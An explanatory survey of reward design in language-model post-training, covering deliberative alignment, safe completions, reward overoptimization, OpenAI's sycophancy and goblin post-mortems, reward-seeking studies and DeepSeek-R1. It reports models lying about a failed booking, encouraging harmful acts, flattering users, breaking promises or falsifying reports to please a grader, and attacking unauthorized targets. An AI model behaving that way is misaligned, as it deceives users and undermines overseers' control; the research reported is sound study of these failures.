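A policy trained with Rule Based Rewards is not given the rules and has to learn them from its rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the rules directly. OpenAI used this method on its early reasoning models, including o1, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, has the model reason about the policy and answer, and uses a judge that is also given the policy to filter out poor examples. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the policy scores the responses.

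In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

No person writes or labels the responses in this process. In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argued that as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their outputs, so human expertise should go into evaluation instead. They reported that o1 resisted more attempts to trick it than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 also reasons and GPT-4o doesn't, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new safety training. The paper's ablations are better evidence. In them, fine-tuning gave the model a strong start and reinforcement learning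 then refined its reasoning.

### Safe completions in GPT-5

Deliberative alignment still taught a model to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes in wording could change that choice. OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions when a user asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

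For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to answer fully, to give only general guidance, or to decline and suggest alternatives. One reward model scored the response's safety s from 0 to 1, and another scored its helpfulness h, which included useful warnings and alternatives. The reward was their product:

reward = h × s.

When the helpfulness score h and the safety score s are multiplied, a safety score of zero makes the reward zero, however helpful the response is. With invented scores, full instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 earn 0, a bare refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns 0.2, and a refusal with good alternatives might earn 0.6. Mu and colleagues instead used a sum, in which a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh a safety penalty.

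Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that were otherwise trained alike. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%. In automatic grading, the new model was also safer where the user's intent was unclear, but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about crime. GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

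### Rubrics as rewards outside safety

Rules can also be used to reward good answers to questions that have no simple check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025) had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items for each question in medicine and science. In one version, the reward was the total weight of the items a response satisfied, divided by the total weight of all the items. Suppose a rubric on chest pain has an essential item, to advise emergency care (weight 1.0), an important one, to ask about other symptoms (0.7), and a pitfall, to avoid false reassurance (0.9). A response that advises emergency care and avoids false reassurance, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, earns 1.9/2.6, or 0.73. Giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating worked better.

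They trained models with GRPO and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| What the judge used to score responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

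Gunjal and colleagues wrote that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Turning a good reference answer into a rubric produced the larger gain. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours models trained on them, but the method also improved scores on a multiple-choice science test.

The paper appeared in July 2025, more than two years after OpenAI described rubrics in GPT-4's training and a few weeks before the report on safe completions. The underlying idea had been published even earlier. Both the GPT-4 report and Mu and colleagues cite Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot trained on people's judgments of whether it had broken specific rules. Gunjal and colleagues added a separate rubric for each question and used rubrics for expert reasoning. A generic rubric applied to every question did worse.

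*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a later project that used rubrics to reward answers to open-ended questions and automatic checks to reward the rest. The combination worked better than either method alone.

### What people still decide

People still choose the rules, and a new rule can change the model's behaviour considerably. OpenAI's old policy on crime was based on whether a user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, while its policy for GPT-5 is based on whether the response would make harm materially easier. GPT-5 can therefore answer a question about car thieves' most effective tactics with a broad overview of well-known methods.

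Mu and colleagues also checked the grader by labelling 518 responses by hand and rewriting its instructions until its answers matched their labels well. Their largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and their smallest only 43.8%, so the same rules can produce a very different reward with a weaker grader.

Human comparisons remained part of the reward. When Mu and colleagues dropped the ordinary reward model's score on safety prompts, needless refusals rose slightly. They expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggested leaving qualities like coherence to human comparisons. Yuan and colleagues did not say whether the helpfulness model they used for safe completions was trained on human feedback. OpenAI also used ChatGPT users' ratings as a reward in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

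### OpenAI's statements in 2026

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., June 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI with synthetic but realistic conversations, each of which tested a trait such as honesty or openness to correction under pressure. The researchers mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing.

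That count doesn't measure the size of the gains, and many of the evaluations measure related behaviour. Two further tests are more persuasive. A model trained on these traits only in health conversations also became less deceptive and less prone to exploiting its rewards elsewhere. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health. The researchers don't say in their post what graded the conversations in training, nor that OpenAI used the recipe in a product.

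OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026. According to the card, OpenAI uses a large and varied set of examples to teach Astra its Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Training also penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. The card doesn't explain how OpenAI improved its grading during reinforcement learning.

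Earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while attempting difficult cybersecurity problems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI then paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for training environments.

OpenAI tested whether the penalty for cheating carried over to new situations by giving models very hard hacking problems and planting an easier, unauthorized target nearby. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of trials at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.

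The UK government's AI Security Institute found less reassuring results in its own simulations. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it is unclear how the model would act in a real one. OpenAI also found that, as training went on, Astra's chain of thought referred slightly more often to how its work would be graded or monitored.

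## Two OpenAI post-mortems: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

In May 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI published accounts of two training mistakes. The first had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the second had made it keep mentioning goblins. Developers rarely disclose which reward led to a behaviour, so the accounts are useful evidence of how a large company trains a product. By 2025, researchers had already studied much of what went wrong, usually in experiments with a single, fixed reward.

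### The over-optimization curve

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that summaries get worse when a policy is optimized too far against a reward model. Measuring this was expensive because every point on their curve needed new human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model in place of human judges. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

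The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the curve for reinforcement learning is

gold score = d × (α − β log d).

For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, it is

gold score = d × (α − β d).

The starting policy scores zero. α and β depend on the proxy, and with a larger β, the proxy's errors cancel the gains sooner. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.5, when d is 7.4 and the KL is about 55. At a KL of about 400, the gold score is back to zero, although the proxy's score may still be rising.

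Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline. More comparisons also helped beyond about 2,000, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes this gap and aims to fill it.

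The experiments also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a protection. With a penalty, the gold score stopped improving earlier in training, but at any given KL it was the same as without one. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. Methods without a reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

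In this design, an answer counts as good if the gold model scores it highly. The curves therefore show the harm from copying the gold model imperfectly, but they can't show what happens when the gold model itself scores the wrong answers highly.

### Judges who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

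The team then looked for a cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model to predict the labeller's choice from those descriptions. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of the labeller's choice. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful responses.

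The reward model used to train Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. For 266 common misconceptions, the researchers compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against one that corrected them. The reward model scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. People also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more judgments from non-experts might not solve the problem.

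The evidence that optimization increases sycophancy is mixed. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two forms of sycophancy. Two forms increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but both were present before it began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were partly responsible for sycophancy.

Later work supports a mixed explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) from five model families. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so to some extent. The stages tested included supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only source of sycophancy.

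These studies measure how a model's answers change. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the field doesn't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### Ratings from users

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed the method's known problems, grouped by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They called a problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if a full solution would need a different method. Their examples for human feedback include these:

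| Problem | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing representative labellers is hard | Tractable | OpenAI selected people who agreed with its researchers |
| People see only part of what happened | Tractable | A robot hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of towards the object |
| People judge difficult tasks poorly | Fundamental | Evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries |
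| People can be misled | Fundamental | A confident tone can win approval for a wrong answer |
| Good feedback costs more | Fundamental | Companies may turn to free data from users, which can be biased |

The last row anticipated the GPT-4o case by almost two years. The researchers said the distinction between the two types was not sharp. For instance, they classed pandering to labellers' biases as tractable and deceiving labellers as fundamental, but a flattering response can do both.

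In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on user ratings might change a model's behavior. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings using KTO, a method that doesn't require pairs of responses to compare, and then collected ratings of the updated model.

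Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use by users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit in this way. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving the others suitable advice. Such a change would hardly affect an average over all users. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the behaviour, and using another model to remove bad conversations sometimes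 led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful responses. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are among real users.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

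The account begins with an unusually direct description of OpenAI's normal process. The company fine-tunes a base model on responses written by people or by existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. These cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. For an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model.

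This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

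An invented example shows how this can happen even if the weight on the primary signal stays the same. A user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The developer has added two signals to the primary one. The first predicts user ratings, and the second measures how well a response fits what the system remembers of the user. The primary signal has a weight of 1, and each new signal has a weight of 0.4. A frank response scores 0.8 on the primary signal, 0.4 on predicted ratings and 0.4 on fit with memory. A flattering response scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8.

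| Signals in the reward | Frank response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary signal and user ratings | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Primary signal and fit with memory | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| All three | 1.12 | 1.18 |

If a developer tested each new signal alone, the frank response would score higher both times, but training with both signals makes flattery more likely. The memory signal is invented for this example. OpenAI said only that memory had sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, not that it supplied a reward.

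OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

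The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this failure because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and testing with their ratings makes the flattery look like an improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell when a policy exploited the proxy, but here users' approval could keep rising while the advice got worse.

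OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results were good, and to consider an early trial for volunteers.

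The account is strong evidence about OpenAI's process, because the company was describing its own decisions and admitting a mistake. Its explanation of the cause is weaker. OpenAI did not say how it weighted the reward signals, what the primary signal was, or how often the model flattered users before and after the update. It also published no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed. OpenAI did not say whether it would stop using the thumbs data, which it described as often useful.

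### Goblins

The second case was much less serious, but OpenAI traced it further. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was overly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

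The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI had instructed the model to use playful language in this personality, which partly explained the difference.

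OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This was a better test than counting how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, because it compared responses to the same task. But the percentage shows how widespread the preference was, not how strong. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, so the playfulness, rather than the word, might have raised the reward. Scoring the same response with the word replaced would separate these explanations, but OpenAI reported no such test.

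OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. During training, however, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the rewarded setting to the rest of the model's behaviour.

The habit could also spread from one stage of training to another. Reinforcement learning made goblins more frequent in the model's responses, and developers often reuse such responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples learns to mention goblins even if nobody rewards it for doing so again. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

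OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to discourage them. The increase supports the idea that the habit could outlast the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the reused examples, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from them.

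### Many rewards, and models that learn from earlier models

In a typical experiment, such as those by Gao and colleagues, researchers train a policy with one reward model and hold everything else fixed, which lets them identify causes. In OpenAI's accounts, the reward has many parts, those parts change between versions, some apply only to certain prompts, and one model's responses can become another model's training data. A reward that works well when tested alone can fail when combined with others, and removing a bad reward does not remove its effects from existing data.

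Research on how behaviours spread under several rewards is recent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics and measures how common a behaviour is by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that show it. The behaviour's advantage, g, is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. In the simplest equation of this kind, each batch of training changes the log-odds by a learning constant times g.

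Suppose a verbal habit appears in 0.1% of responses, the constant is 0.02 and g is 0.5 (all invented numbers). Each batch adds 0.01 to the log-odds, so after 500 batches they have risen by 5 and the habit appears in about 13% of responses. A small but steady advantage can therefore make a habit common, even if testers would hardly have noticed it at first.

The Beam team measured its model before reinforcement learning, fitted the learning constant on a single run, and predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The method also predicted whether a particular misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't include a comparable calculation or the figures needed to make one, including how often the word appeared before training and how large its reward advantage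 was.

The equation suggests why goblins increased by similar proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt. If training changes something the model uses in both settings, it may add the same amount to the log-odds in each. Adding 1.1 roughly triples the rate of any rare behaviour, for example from 1% to 2.9% in one setting and from 0.01% to 0.03% in the other. Nobody has published a test of this explanation for the goblins.

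### Models that try to please the grader

Training can produce flattery or goblins just by making high-scoring responses more likely, and nothing in either account suggests that the models knew what their rewards favoured. In 2026, researchers studied a different possibility, that a model learns to work out what its grader scores highly and acts on that.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn a high reward but that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on that reasoning. A program that steers a boat in circles in a video game to collect points is reward-hacking, but it cannot reason about rewards. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking,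 even though it behaves as intended. By these definitions, the goblins look like a mild case of reward-hacking without reward-seeking.

A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly while a grader rewards good behaviour, so observing its behaviour is not enough to identify it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and other documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second set reversed the two. If the first copy is then more willing than the second to sacrifice honesty to complete a task, the model is giving more weight to what the grader rewards than to what the leadership wants.

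The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
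|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The model also increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers on harmless choices of coding style. Its preferences between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so it was not simply becoming more obedient.

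The researchers checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's website, also describes models trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model favoured.

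These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. They do not show that the released o3 behaved this way, because the checkpoints had no safety training. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than it had before reading them, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The grader in the documents scored verifiable rewards, so the study provides little evidence on whether models learn to please human raters in the same way.

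*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the finding. This was a project for a training course, but the code, documents and results are public, so others can check it.

The outcome may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a simple mathematical model. A trick that works in only one training environment gets reinforced only there, while reasoning about what earns reward can help in all of them. If a developer spreads 10,000 training steps evenly over 100 environments, a trick specific to one environment gets 100 steps of practice, while the general strategy could get all 10,000. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very rare. Variety might help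 explain why the effect appeared in o3 but not in Olmo 3. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so testing this would mean training copies of one model on narrower and wider sets of tasks.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about these pressures have been qualitative. The researchers want to test them with measurements so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait.

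## DeepSeek-R1 and the open-weight recipes of 2026

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 already worked this way, but DeepSeek also published how it had trained its model. Most of the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, such as a point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek used reward models that predict people's preferences only near the end of training. Two months earlier, the Allen Institute had used verifiable rewards in the last stage of training Tülu 3.

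By 2026, several developers of open-weight models were training separate specialists, mostly with rewards of this kind, and then combining them into one model. These recipes still used preferences, but often just to train a single specialist or with a model making the judgments.

### GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and a check or a reward model scores each one. A response's advantage is

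advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training makes everything in the two correct responses more probable, including any bad step that did not prevent a correct answer.

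Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

GRPO removes PPO's value function, an extra model that predicts the eventual reward at each token. That model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the reward normally arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that long reasoning makes this worse, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written.

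GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. For R1, DeepSeek set the clipping so loosely that a token's probability could rise to 11 times its starting value within a batch before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further, compared with 1.2 times in a typical PPO run. DeepSeek found that tighter clipping cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while looser clipping risked instability.

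GRPO does not depend on verifiable rewards. In its first use, a learned reward model scored 64 responses to each question, and accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. When Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. GRPO's benefit was mainly that it needed less computing and tuning.

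### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer.

The reward was the sum of two equally weighted checks. One tested whether the answer was correct, by comparing it with a reference answer or running a program against test cases. The other tested whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because proofs could not easily be checked.

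Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses had become much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start.

Guo and colleagues concluded that the base model already had much of this potential, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power had brought it out. Their account of the base model's training data supports this view. It describes a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. So although R1-Zero learned to reason at length without human examples in post-training, it had seen plenty of reasoning before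 post-training began.

The KL penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty could slow the policy's drift from the base model, but it didn't limit how far the policy could drift over the whole run.

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open questions.

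### From R1-Zero to R1

To make a usable assistant, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** R1-Zero generated solutions to thousands of problems, and the researchers kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
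2. **Reasoning training.** Reinforcement learning used the same kinds of check as R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people could read the output more easily.
3. **Rejection sampling.** The new model generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, then fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set.
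4. **Final reinforcement learning.** This stage mixed the automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek's researchers say that the first-person style of R1's reasoning, with its frequent "I", was a product decision. They warn that it may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects DeepSeek's choices rather than human-like intelligence.

They also published scores after each stage:

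| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, programming | IF-Eval, precise instructions | AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reasoning training | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
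| After the final stage (R1) | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning training raised the AIME score by 15 points and left scores on the open-ended benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard roughly unchanged. The final stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard, but less than 2 on AIME. So verifiable rewards did not make preference training redundant, at least on these tests.

The last row probably overstates how well the method works, though. A language model judges both open-ended benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's judging prompt to build the training data for its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on criteria close to the test's.

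The whole process, including R1-Zero, cost about $294,000 in computing at rental prices, not counting the base model. That is a small fraction of what Lambert estimates Meta spent on preference data.

### Learned rewards for 400 steps

DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier assistant, rather than by humans. V3 compared two responses to each prompt four times, with their order chosen at random each time. The researchers averaged the verdicts, kept only clear preferences, and ensured that the preferred responses were not longer overall than the rejected ones, which gave 66,000 pairs. By this reference's definitions, R1's helpfulness training was AI feedback. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

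The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer.

Guo and colleagues used these reward models for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead the policy to exploit them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell. They had ruled out learned rewards for reasoning tasks, both because of this risk and because retraining a reward model as the policy changes takes extra computing.

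DeepSeek's researchers expect reinforcement learning to keep improving models on any task with a reliable check, but they call scaling it up an open problem for tasks without one, such as writing. For those tasks, they trained the model on supervised examples made with human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

If the final stage kept the earlier batch size of 512 responses, its 400 steps of preference training covered about 205,000 responses, some of them still scored by automatic checks. OpenAI had used 256,000 for InstructGPT, and Meta between 100,000 and 200,000 for each PPO run on Llama 2. R1-Zero alone trained on more than 5 million. By these figures, preference training had stayed about the same size, while DeepSeek added a much larger amount of training scored by automatic checks.

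### Specialists at DeepSeek

For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek started from one base model and trained a separate specialist for each domain with large-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert counts six in his summary on Interconnects. The specialists then generated training data for the general model. A final GRPO stage combined reasoning, agent tasks and what DeepSeek calls human alignment, so that improving one would be less likely to damage another.

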